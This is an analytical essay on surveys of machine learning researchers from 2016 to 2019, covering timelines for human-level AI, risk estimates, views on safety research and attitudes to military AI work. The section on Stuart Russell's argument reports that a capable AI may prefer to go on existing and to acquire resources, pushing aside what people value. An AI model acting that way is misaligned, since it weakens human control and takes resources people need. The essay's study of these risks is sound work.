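The narrow tasks fall somewhere in between. In AI Impacts' tables, 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance. If the framing made no difference, the median chance within 10 years would have been 50% for each of them. It was lower for seven, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. Only 24 to 52 people considered each task, and they were divided between the framings, so any single comparison is weak evidence. Together, though, the answers suggest that the fixed-years framing produces later forecasts mainly for events that seem remote.

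Grace had seen the same tendency in earlier trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it is not limited to AI researchers. It appeared again in the 2022 survey, and in 2023 the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in one framing and 34 in the other.

The cause of this effect is less clear. One possible reason is that asking how many years it will take to reach a 90% chance implies that the chance will eventually reach 90%. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can easily write "5%" beside "40 years", but has no natural answer to the question about 90%. Some participants in 2023 typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and others with similar doubts may have just picked a number. A reader who commented on Grace's post guessed that people forget what year it is and count from 2000 or 2010. That is less likely, because the questionnaire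 asked for a number of years from the present, so nobody had to subtract one date from another.

Grace and colleagues had no good grounds for choosing between the framings. Earlier surveys on HLMI had used fixed probabilities, psychologists who study forecasting had tended to use fixed years, and research on forecasting didn't clearly show which was more accurate. So the team weighted both equally, which produced the 45-year headline figure. This was reasonable, but if one framing gives a truer picture of what researchers believe, averaging it with the other makes the result worse.

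The team reported separate forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor, and the paper's abstract gives both dates. The claim "Researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2061" therefore covers only half of what they found. Grace thinks people should treat such guesses as only weak evidence, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed her about the survey.

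### Where researchers studied, and how senior they were

Forecasts also varied with respondents' origins, for which Grace and colleagues used the region where they had been undergraduates as a proxy. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years among the 68 respondents who had studied in Asia, and within 74 years among the 64 who had studied in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad, so the difference does not simply reflect where respondents worked.

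A regression that controlled for framing, gender, seniority and citations gave a similar result. It associated having studied in North America with a 50% date nearly three times as far away as having studied in Asia. Framing made much less difference, with fixed probabilities shortening the wait by about 29% compared with fixed years.

The gap between Asian and North American forecasts was larger for events that both groups expected later, as was the gap between the framings. For truck drivers, the two forecasts were less than half a year apart, at just over 10 years each. For surgeons, they were about 10 years apart. For full automation of labor, the Asian forecast was 104 years and the North American forecast was 169.

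Grace and colleagues reported the regional gap without explaining it. The gap complicates comparisons between surveys, because if a later conference attracts more people who studied in Asia, the aggregate forecast can become earlier without anyone changing their mind. The gap may have narrowed by 2023, when respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but that figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, not with North America alone.

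In the regression, neither seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, nor citations had a statistically detectable effect on when researchers expected HLMI. Asking only the most cited of these respondents would probably not have changed the date much, which is relevant to Etzioni's view that the most eminent people in the field were the ones to ask. But the respondents' median career length was six years, so few were comparable to AAAI fellows, and a sample of a couple of hundred people could miss a modest effect.

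### Walsh's survey as a check

Specialists in other parts of AI might have seen things differently from these machine learning researchers. Walsh's survey of January and February 2017 offers a check. Besides the 200 authors from two general AI conferences, it included 101 roboticists, who were either authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of a professional society. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives the median dates for HLMI:

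| Chance of HLMI | AI researchers | Roboticists | Readers of The Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Grace and colleagues compared their fixed-probabilities median of 2057 with Walsh's medians of 2061 and 2065. They called the two surveys' questions "almost identical" and concluded that their result also held for experts outside machine learning. The dates are close, especially compared with the 44-year gap between the forecasts of their own Asian and North American respondents.

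Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of human-level AI, which covered most professions, whereas the 2016 survey asked about every task. His respondents were forecasting an easier target and should have given earlier dates, but theirs were slightly later. Either they were more cautious than the machine learning researchers, or respondents in both surveys paid little attention to the exact definition and answered a general question about human-level AI.

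Walsh's dates are also approximate. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and he calculated medians such as 2061 by interpolating between the two nearest options. For example, if 40% of respondents had chosen 2050 or earlier and 63% had chosen 2075 or earlier, a straight line between those points would cross 50% at 2061. The 90% dates of 2109 and 2118 are less reliable, because they fall after the last year on the list and depend on how he treated "after 2100".

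Walsh's design also bears on the idea that thinking about occupations delays forecasts. Before giving a date for HLMI, his respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. Their dates were still near 2061, far earlier than 2138. Thinking about particular jobs may therefore have little effect. Alternatively, it may have delayed the forecasts by enough to offset Walsh's easier definition of HLMI, which covered only "most" professions and so let respondents leave out the hardest ones.

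The answers about jobs suggest that the dates were more than random guesses, because across the three groups combined, people who expected HLMI later also tended to think fewer occupations were at risk. On average, the AI researchers thought 31 of the 70 occupations were at risk, the roboticists 29 and the readers of The Conversation 36.5. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the largest differences: 39% of the readers thought economists were at risk, compared with 12% of the experts, and 33% thought electrical engineers were, compared with 6% of the experts.

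## The 2016 conference survey: risk, safety research and first readings

Unlike Oren Etzioni, Katja Grace's team also asked researchers whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would do good or harm. Both advocates and doubters of safety work could find support in the results. The median respondent gave HLMI a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly, and just under half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But most thought that one well-known safety problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

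### Five outcomes for humanity

The five-outcome question began by telling respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. Grace and colleagues published the median answer for each outcome, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) later gave the 2016 means:

| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Median | Mean |
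|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for a single outcome, so together they are not the forecast of one typical researcher. If three respondents each put 80% on a different one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every outcome would be 10%. The medians would then total 30%, although each person's answers total 100%.

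Müller and Bostrom had published means, so their results should be compared with the right-hand column. Their 29 most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 21%, compared with 23% in the 2016 survey, and gave catastrophe 8%, compared with 9%. The 2016 respondents were mostly less senior and considered a more demanding kind of machine. The similar results make it less likely that the earlier figures came from a small, unrepresentative group.

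A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more. The mean was 9%. Since the less worried half can have averaged no more than 5%, the more worried half must have averaged about 13% or more.

In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) counted 355 answers to this question, three more than the paper's 352 respondents. About three quarters of the people who agreed to take the survey reached the question.

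The question had no deadline, so the 5% is not a forecast of disaster by any particular date. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist, and those who doubted this would have put the overall chance of disaster lower.

Extinction was also only an example, so respondents could decide for themselves what counted as "extremely bad". The blogger Peter McCluskey suggested in *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) that some may have had much smaller misfortunes in mind, such as AI researchers losing their jobs. AI Impacts tested this in 2022 by asking some respondents explicitly about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts took this as a sign that people answering the old question had not just meant lesser disasters. That inference is reasonable,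 though the evidence comes from a different sample six years later.

Grace found it especially notable that scientists gave a project they knew well a 5% chance of ending that badly, but she added that this might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". People sometimes write 5% when they mean only that they can't rule an outcome out, and a form with five boxes may encourage them to give each some probability. This could explain many of the answers at or near 5%, but it could hardly explain an average of 13% among the more worried half of respondents.

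### What might follow HLMI

One reason to fear HLMI is that far more capable machines might appear soon afterwards, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked about it in three ways. Two of the questions were about how likely a change was within a certain time of HLMI, and AI Impacts gives these medians:

| Change after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
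| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide (e.g. ten times) | 20% | 80% |

Grace and colleagues summarised the results as showing that explosive progress was "possible but improbable". That describes the answers for the two-year period. Over 30 years, the median respondent thought much faster technological progress likely, and vastly superior machines as likely as not. The two-year answers also varied widely, with the middle half of respondents giving from 1% to 25% for vastly superior machines and from 5% to 50% for faster progress.

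For the third question, respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Half the respondents thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 29% thought it likely.

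Another part of the survey bears on how such a loop might work. When respondents imagined that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade, their median estimate was that there would have been 30% less progress. If progress rises as effort to the power a, then

(1/2)^a = 0.7, so a ≈ 0.51.

At that rate, ten times the progress would take nearly 90 times the effort. This is a long extrapolation from a question about halving, which only 71 people answered. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI systems would provide the extra research effort.

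### Stuart Russell's argument

To find out what researchers thought of the case for AI risk itself, the team showed them a passage by Stuart Russell, who was among the worried researchers on Scott Alexander's 2015 list. Russell writes that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions whose expected results score well on the machine's utility function, a numerical measure of what it is trying to achieve. His argument then runs:

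1. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it with its task.
3. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often set the others to extreme values.
4. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

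Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a machine divides 10 units of water between a factory, which gets x, and a town, which gets y, so that x + y = 10. If its objective is to make x as large as possible, it will choose x = 10 and y = 0. If people actually value x × y, the best choice is 5 units each, which scores 25, while the machine's choice scores 0. The machine takes the town's water only because the factory can use it. If the two did not compete for water, maximizing x would not require taking any from the town, and Russell's "often" allows for such cases. His second step makes competition more likely, since a machine that gathers resources for its task leaves fewer for everything else.

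Respondents then answered three questions about the argument:

- **Does it point at an important problem?** 11% said it was not a real problem and 19% that it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field.
- **How valuable is it to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI?** 22% said much less valuable, 41% less valuable, 28% as valuable, 7% more valuable and 1.4% much more valuable.
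- **How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI?** 7% said much easier, 19% easier, 42% as hard, 23% harder and 10% much harder.

AI Impacts gives the fourth option in the first question as "a very important problem". Grace and colleagues left out "very" in their table, which makes the 34% who chose this option sound slightly less concerned.

Of the respondents, 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views, because the two shares add up to 133%.

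These views can be reconciled. Respondents could call the problem important without ranking it against anything else, but they had to compare it with the rest of AI to judge the value of working on it. Only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on than others. 61% called it moderately important at best, close to the 63% who thought work on it less valuable. If these were mostly the same people, their answers were consistent, since a moderately important problem may well be less valuable to work on than a typical one. The published totals don't show how much the two groups overlapped.

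The word "today" also affects how to read the answers, because someone who expected HLMI in 40 years could think the problem very important and still prefer to leave it for later, as Etzioni did.

### What counts as AI safety research

The team also asked about safety research in general. They defined it as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not at improving what the systems can do. Any safety gained as a by-product of making systems more capable did not count. They gave four examples:

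- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness;
- research on long-term existential risks from AI;
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification;
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

Respondents then said how much society should prioritise this research, compared with how much it already did. In the paper's table, 5% said much less, 6% less, 41% about the same, 35% more and 12% much more.

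Published totals for these answers differ slightly. In the table, the totals are 47% for "more" and 11% for "less", but Grace and colleagues wrote 48% and 12% in their text. Rounding can explain this difference. For example, 35.4% and 12.4% round to 35% and 12%, which add up to 47%, but their unrounded sum is 47.8%, which rounds to 48%. AI Impacts later gave 49% and 13%, with 38% instead of 41% for "about the same". Rounding cannot change a single answer by three points, so AI Impacts probably counted a slightly different set of responses. According to a note in the paper's table, the figures there are for a version of the question that included the definition above, so the later count may have also covered other versions.

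Whichever figure is right, respondents could have chosen "more" for different reasons. A researcher frustrated by how opaque neural networks were could want more work on interpretability while thinking that extinction was science fiction. Another might want better policy on jobs or privacy. The fourth example does not fit the definition well, since maximising benefits differs from minimising risks. The result therefore shows considerable support for making AI safer in a broad sense, but not how many researchers wanted more work on existential risk.

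Respondents could also call for more safety research without saying what society should do less of or whether they would change their own work. They had to judge how much priority safety research already had, and those who pictured a few specialists in 2016 would have judged this very differently from those who pictured all of software testing. This may be why 47% wanted more safety research while only 8% thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems.

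Respondents who voted for "about the same" or "less" safety research were not necessarily optimistic either. Grace pointed out that someone who thinks an extremely bad outcome is very likely may consider the situation hopeless and see no use in safety research.

### What researchers thought outsiders misunderstood

Some respondents also said how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought that the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. AI Impacts sorted the comments of the 74 who explained what the main misunderstandings were, and some comments fell into more than one category:

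| Outsiders' supposed mistake | Comments |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the present rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating what AI can already do, in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating how far AI is from general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expecting humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| Relying too much on fiction | 7 |
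| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Relying on poor reporting | 5 |

A few respondents thought outsiders were not worried enough. Two said that people underestimated systemic risks to society, and two said that people thought strong AI was further away than it was.

Grace read the comments about how far off general AI was and what AI could already do as one view. On this view, the impressive examples the public sees are a large share of what AI can do, AI often fails at slight variations on them, and nobody knows how to make it general. She took this view seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she might have thought.

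But she also suspected that some researchers had misread the people they disagreed with. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they conclude that anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon. Etzioni had made a similar assumption when he treated a distant date as evidence that there was no threat.

Several of the comments do not address Russell's argument. He explicitly set aside consciousness, and the machine he describes causes harm by pursuing the objective it was given, not by going outside its programming. The question's wording made such mismatches more likely because, as Grace acknowledged, "people's concerns" could mean anything from Russell's worry about unconstrained variables to newspaper stories about killer robots. A respondent could think most public fears foolish and still find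 Russell's problem important.

### The first readings, 2017–2021

When the paper appeared in May 2017, its abstract listed dates for machines to translate languages, drive trucks and take over all human jobs, but none of the answers about risk. Some early coverage also focused on dates. *Rise of the Machines* (2017), a blog post of 11 June, introduced the survey as a set of predictions and quoted the abstract. A Spanish headline credited to El País, which survives among the links to Grace's post of 8 June, said that machines would not retire people until 2140, close to the survey's forecast of 2138 for full automation of labor. The much less reassuring forecast for HLMI was 77 years earlier.

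In that post, Grace put more weight on the answers about risk. She wrote that there was "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". She said it had previously been hard to tell whether the researchers who voiced concern were a loud minority or the visible part of a larger group, and that the survey suggested the latter.

The survey supports her claim better for the premises than for the conclusions. Seven in ten respondents thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important. For the conclusion that people should work on it, she cited the third who thought this at least as valuable as work on other problems, but nearly two thirds thought it less valuable. Support for more safety research also fell just short of a majority, and that question covered a much broader field.

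Scott Alexander noticed the same split. He thought the survey disproved the claim that real AI researchers did not believe in safety research, but he found it odd that so many accepted the arguments and so few treated the matter as urgent. He compared them to people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but do not do so.

Alexander supported this with a rough calculation. He assumed that 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, that 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and that 70% accepted Russell's point. Multiplying these gives 14% who held all three views, yet only 5% placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field. He acknowledged that the beliefs might not be independent. His first figure was also too high, because he drew it from the aggregate forecast, which reached 10% earlier than the median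 respondent's did. If the true share were 20%, for example, the product would be about 6%, close to the 5% observed.

In July 2017 McCluskey offered several explanations for why researchers might see a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and not find it pressing. The survey's other answers help to test some of them:

- **The problem may be easy.** Only 26% of respondents thought Russell's problem easier than others in the field.
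- **It may be hopeless.** Few respondents seem to have thought so, since only 10% called it much harder than other problems.
- **It may become easier later, when people understand AI better.** McCluskey guessed that this explained 30% to 60% of the puzzle. It fits the low value that respondents put on working on the problem "today".
- **Researchers may take comfort from their colleagues' calm and not look into the matter.** McCluskey doubted that this explained much by 2017, because leading researchers had begun to express uncertainty. But a third of respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about when HLMI would arrive.
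- **The personal cost may be too high.** If one researcher's work has a 0.01% chance of removing a 5% risk of extinction, but a 50% chance of costing that researcher a job, the work is worthwhile only to someone who values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as the job.

McCluskey was not reassured. Even the more promising explanations sounded to him like "Trust me, I know what I'm doing".

In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, McCluskey (2017) questioned whether researchers' forecasts were worth much, citing the gap between their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor. He suggested that researchers might be telling funders and voters what each wanted to hear, namely that AI would solve problems within a career and that it would not take voters' jobs. The survey was confidential, so respondents had little reason to try to please either group. But his doubt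 about their foresight also applies to the survey's 5% risk estimate, because people whose dates shift by decades with the wording may not have a settled view of the risk. McCluskey took this doubt as a reason to be less certain, not less worried, and widened his own 90% range for the arrival of human-level AI from between 10 and 300 years to between 8 and 400.

The figures reached a wider audience in 2020 through *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord reported that 70% of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument, that 48% wanted safety research to have more priority and only 12% wanted it to have less, and that half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. He found the last figure the most remarkable and asked in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would see such a risk in the field's ultimate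 goal. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, later reproduced the book's 13 pages on AI so that more people could share them.

Ord's numbers match the paper, but a sceptic could use the same survey to argue against him. He cited the 70% without mentioning the 63% who thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. Respondents had said that Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, which is a weaker claim than agreeing with the argument. Calling the respondents "leading" was also generous, since their median career was six years. His comparison with other fields remains a guess until someone asks, say, virologists or nuclear engineers about the same five outcomes, because they might also give the worst one a 5% chance.

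## The 2019 survey: governance attitudes and repeated forecasts

In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and several new colleagues surveyed a new group of machine learning researchers. Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on Katja Grace's 2016 survey, and they repeated its main forecasting questions. They also asked whom researchers trusted to control AI and what work they would refuse to do, which the 2016 survey had not covered. Respondents distrusted armed forces, wanted more AI safety research, and gave almost the same date for human-level AI as researchers had in 2016.

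### Who took part

The team emailed everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and collected answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error left some questions off the forms sent to part of the sample, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. They also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016.

The two papers on the survey give different response rates for the same 524 responses. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports 17%, based on all 3,030 people contacted, including the 2016 respondents. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues report 20%, based on only the 2,652 new authors, and count 84 responses from the 2016 group separately. If those 84 were in addition to the 524, about 20% of everyone contacted responded. If the 524 included them, about 17% of the new authors responded.

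### Whom researchers trusted

Respondents imagined that an organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and said how far they would trust it to act in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations chosen at random, so most of the averages rest on 100 to 134 people. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets them beside the results of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults:

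| Organisation | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental AI research body, similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
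| Tencent | 0.69 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

The two groups disagreed most about the military. The American public trusted it as much as it trusted university researchers, and more than any other organisation on the list. Machine learning researchers who worked in the United States put it below "not too much trust", although only 56 of them rated it. The public answered slightly different questions, about confidence in each organisation to develop or manage AI, so small differences between the columns may come from the wording. The wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.83 on a three-point scale. Of the American companies, both groups clearly trusted Facebook least.

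The high score for an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is harder to interpret because no such body existed. Respondents were comparing an idea with companies and governments whose conduct they could criticise. The team also pointed out that the neutral scientific organisations researchers trusted most had only a small part in developing or managing AI.

The low trust scores for Chinese organisations depended heavily on where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from a Chinese university gave Tencent an average of 1.59, against 0.54 from those with an American one. For the Chinese government, the averages were 1.30 and 0.14. Each average comes from 14 to 27 people, but the pattern held when the team combined all the technology companies. Respondents who had studied in China trusted both Western and Chinese companies more than those who had studied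 in the United States, and rated the two groups more similarly. An average for "AI researchers" therefore partly reflects how many respondents studied in each country.

### Which problems seemed most important

Respondents also rated 13 problems by how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Each person rated five of them, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Bias in criminal justice scored highest (2.59), followed by the safety of autonomous vehicles (2.58), critical failures of AI systems such as a power outage lasting several days (2.57), data privacy (2.55) and mass surveillance (2.53).

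This order means little, since each average has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gap between first place and fifth. Researchers thought nearly every problem on the list was important. Only those near the bottom scored clearly lower: living standards for people who lose their jobs to automation (2.27), bias in hiring (2.18) and, much lower, the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI (1.77).

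The American public gave US–China competition 2.52. The team suspected that their wording might explain part of the gap between researchers and the public, because a researcher could see the danger and still doubt that "tech companies and governments" would reduce it through careful management. But the public rated the same problem highly, so the wording can explain the gap only if researchers interpreted it differently.

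Making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" ranked tenth of the 13, with a score of 2.35, well above "somewhat important". The result resembles the 2016 answers about Stuart Russell's argument, when most researchers called the problem he described important but few put it among the most important in the field. The ten-year limit may have lowered the score. Someone who associated alignment with human-level machines, and did not expect those until about 2060, had reason to rank it below problems that courts and car makers already faced.

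### Reviewing research before publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and, fearing malicious use, at first released only a smaller version. Withholding the full model was unusual in a field that generally shares its results openly, and researchers argued over whether it was right. OpenAI released the full model later that year.

Zhang's team asked about a related practice, which they called pre-publication review. If work had some chance of harmful effects, its lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing it, and could decide, for example, to leave something out. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of respondents agreed that machine learning institutions should do this, given the time it would take researchers, and 33% disagreed.

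This majority was weaker than it looks, since only 20% agreed strongly, while 39% agreed somewhat. The question had no neutral option apart from "I don't know", so people with no firm view otherwise had to lean one way. The proposal was also modest, since it called for a serious conversation and gave nobody outside the project a veto.

Respondents did not see review as a reason for general secrecy, and 84% said that researchers must always make a high-level description of their methods public. Only 22% said this of the trained model, which others can use directly. OpenAI had withheld the trained GPT-2 model while describing the work in a paper, so many researchers could accept its decision without giving up their belief in open science. NeurIPS moved toward such review in 2020, when it first required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical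 grounds.

### Weapons, surveillance and supplies

The team asked about three kinds of work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research. Each person considered two of them, so between 281 and 306 people answered about each:

| Work by researchers in the respondent's country | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Neither | Support | Don't know or no answer |
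|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | 16% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Surveillance technology for intelligence agencies | 20% | 21% | 26% | 28% | 5% |
| Algorithms for military logistics | 6% | 8% | 36% | 44% | 6% |

The question defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can choose targets and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Nearly three quarters of respondents opposed work on these weapons, but supporters of work on military logistics outnumbered opponents three to one. Most respondents therefore objected to particular uses of AI rather than to the armed forces themselves, though they had little trust in the military to shape AI for the public good.

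Those who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up. For lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of the opponents would avoid the project, 61% would sign a petition and 42% would "resign or threaten to resign". The team turned this last figure into a share of everyone who had considered such weapons:

0.42 × 225 opponents ≈ 95 people, and 95 / 306 ≈ 31%.

The often-quoted 31% includes people who would only threaten to resign. For surveillance technology, 11% of everyone who answered would resign or threaten to.

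### What American AI professionals thought of defence work

Most of Zhang's respondents worked in universities, where few people had to decide about military contracts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, put similar questions to people in American companies. CSET used LinkedIn profiles to find employees with AI skills, emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and got 160 responses, a rate of 4% (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*).

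Of the 140 respondents who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the US Department of Defense, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative. Respondents considered interesting research and the chance to do good the best reasons to take such work. The most common reasons to refuse it were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield or back-office ones, and were more willing to take part if the money was only for basic research.

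At first sight these people seem much friendlier to the military than the conference authors. Working in industry does not seem to explain the difference. The 82 industry respondents in the survey by Zhang's team opposed autonomous weapons just as strongly as the academics did, and opposed surveillance work somewhat more.

The difference more likely comes from what people had in mind when they answered. CSET asked about defence projects in general, and its battlefield example was a project to improve soldiers' augmented reality headsets, not a weapon that fires by itself. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the first results with a 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In that survey, 71% of software engineers and technical staff in industry were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, close to the 74% of conference authors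 who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Most engineers in the RAND survey were comfortable with many other military uses of AI, such as help in natural disasters.

CSET's results are also less certain than those of the conference survey. Aiken and her colleagues warned that respondents might view the Department of Defense differently from people who did not reply, and called their findings a step towards understanding the industry. CSET later gave the number of responses as 164 and the response rate as 1.4%, not 4%. The RAND survey had 1,178 responses, but a response rate of only 1.1%.

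### From stated intentions to action

People who say in a survey that they would resign don't have to follow through. Google's contract for Project Maven offers a rough check on such answers, because its employees faced a real choice. Under the contract, Google was to help the Department of Defense develop software that detects and classifies objects in images. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Aiken and colleagues report that employees also staged a walkout and that several resigned.

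The protest against Maven therefore produced hundreds of signatures for every resignation. The gap was much smaller in Zhang's survey, where 45% of those who answered about lethal autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The answers about surveillance technology may be a better comparison, since Maven did not involve a weapon that fires on its own. There, 25% would sign and 11% would resign or threaten to, a ratio of about two to one.

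This comparison suggests that the answers about petitions predicted behaviour much better than the answers about resigning. The test is imperfect, because nobody counted the employees who privately threatened to leave, and Google gave way before most of its critics had to decide whether to go. When a protest succeeds early, few people resign, even if many meant what they said.

Microsoft employees had less success. In 2018, some of them called on the company to drop its bid for a large Department of Defense cloud computing contract, but it kept the bid and won the contract in October 2019. Researchers' opinions can therefore influence a company's decisions without determining them. Of the respondents surveyed by Zhang's team, 59% supported Google's withdrawal from Maven and 9% opposed it, but most respondents would have borne none of the cost.

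Just over half of CSET's respondents had worked for an employer with defence contracts, and CSET reports that 27% had worked directly on a project with Department of Defense funding. Those with such experience were more positive about doing more such work. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people with strong objections may have avoided such employers, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

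CSET later described its questions about willingness as measuring behaviour, unlike RAND's questions about comfort. They come closer to doing so, but respondents were still only predicting what they would do. There is little better evidence. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found limited research, beyond anecdotal case studies, on whether concern about ethical AI affects the department's ability to attract commercial AI firms.

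### A new definition of AI safety

The team also asked again how much priority AI safety research should have, and 68% of 284 respondents chose "more" or "much more", up from 47% in 2016. The share who chose "much more" rose from 12% to 30%, and the share who wanted less fell from 11% to 5%.

Sampling error alone would not explain a rise of this size, but the two groups read different definitions of safety research. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making AI systems more capable. The 2019 survey defined it as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intended. The team changed the definition after consulting people who worked on AI safety.

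The new definition covered much ordinary engineering. For example, making a company's speech recogniser work better in noisy rooms would not have counted as safety research in 2016, because the aim was a more capable product and any gain in safety was a by-product. In 2019 it could count as making the system more robust. Few engineers would want less reliable or less trustworthy systems, so safety research is easier to support when it is described in these terms.

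The examples also changed. Both lists included work to make AI algorithms interpretable, but the 2016 list also included policy research and research on long-term existential risks. The 2019 list instead included robustness to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and work to ensure that a system's behaviour matched its operator's true intentions. A researcher who thought talk of extinction was silly would have disliked part of the 2016 list but probably nothing in the 2019 list.

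The new wording also left out some dangers, including misuse. A weapon that always did what its operator wanted would satisfy the definition, even if the operator wanted to cause harm. Support for safety research in this sense therefore differs from support for preventing misuse, although the same respondents showed plenty of concern about misuse elsewhere in the survey.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports "significant growth" in support for safety research but acknowledges that the different definitions might be responsible. The team could have measured the effect of the definition by showing the old one to a random half of the respondents, as Grace's team had done with different ways of asking for dates. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise from 47% to 68% came from a change in opinion and how much from the change in the question.

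Support may have grown somewhat, since AI safety had become more familiar. Only 3% of the 2019 respondents were not at all familiar with it, while 15% were very familiar. But those who knew more about it were only slightly more inclined to prioritize it, and the relationship was too weak to be statistically reliable. Support extended beyond specialists, as one would expect when the definition of AI safety covered so much of every researcher's work.

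### A 50% chance by 2060

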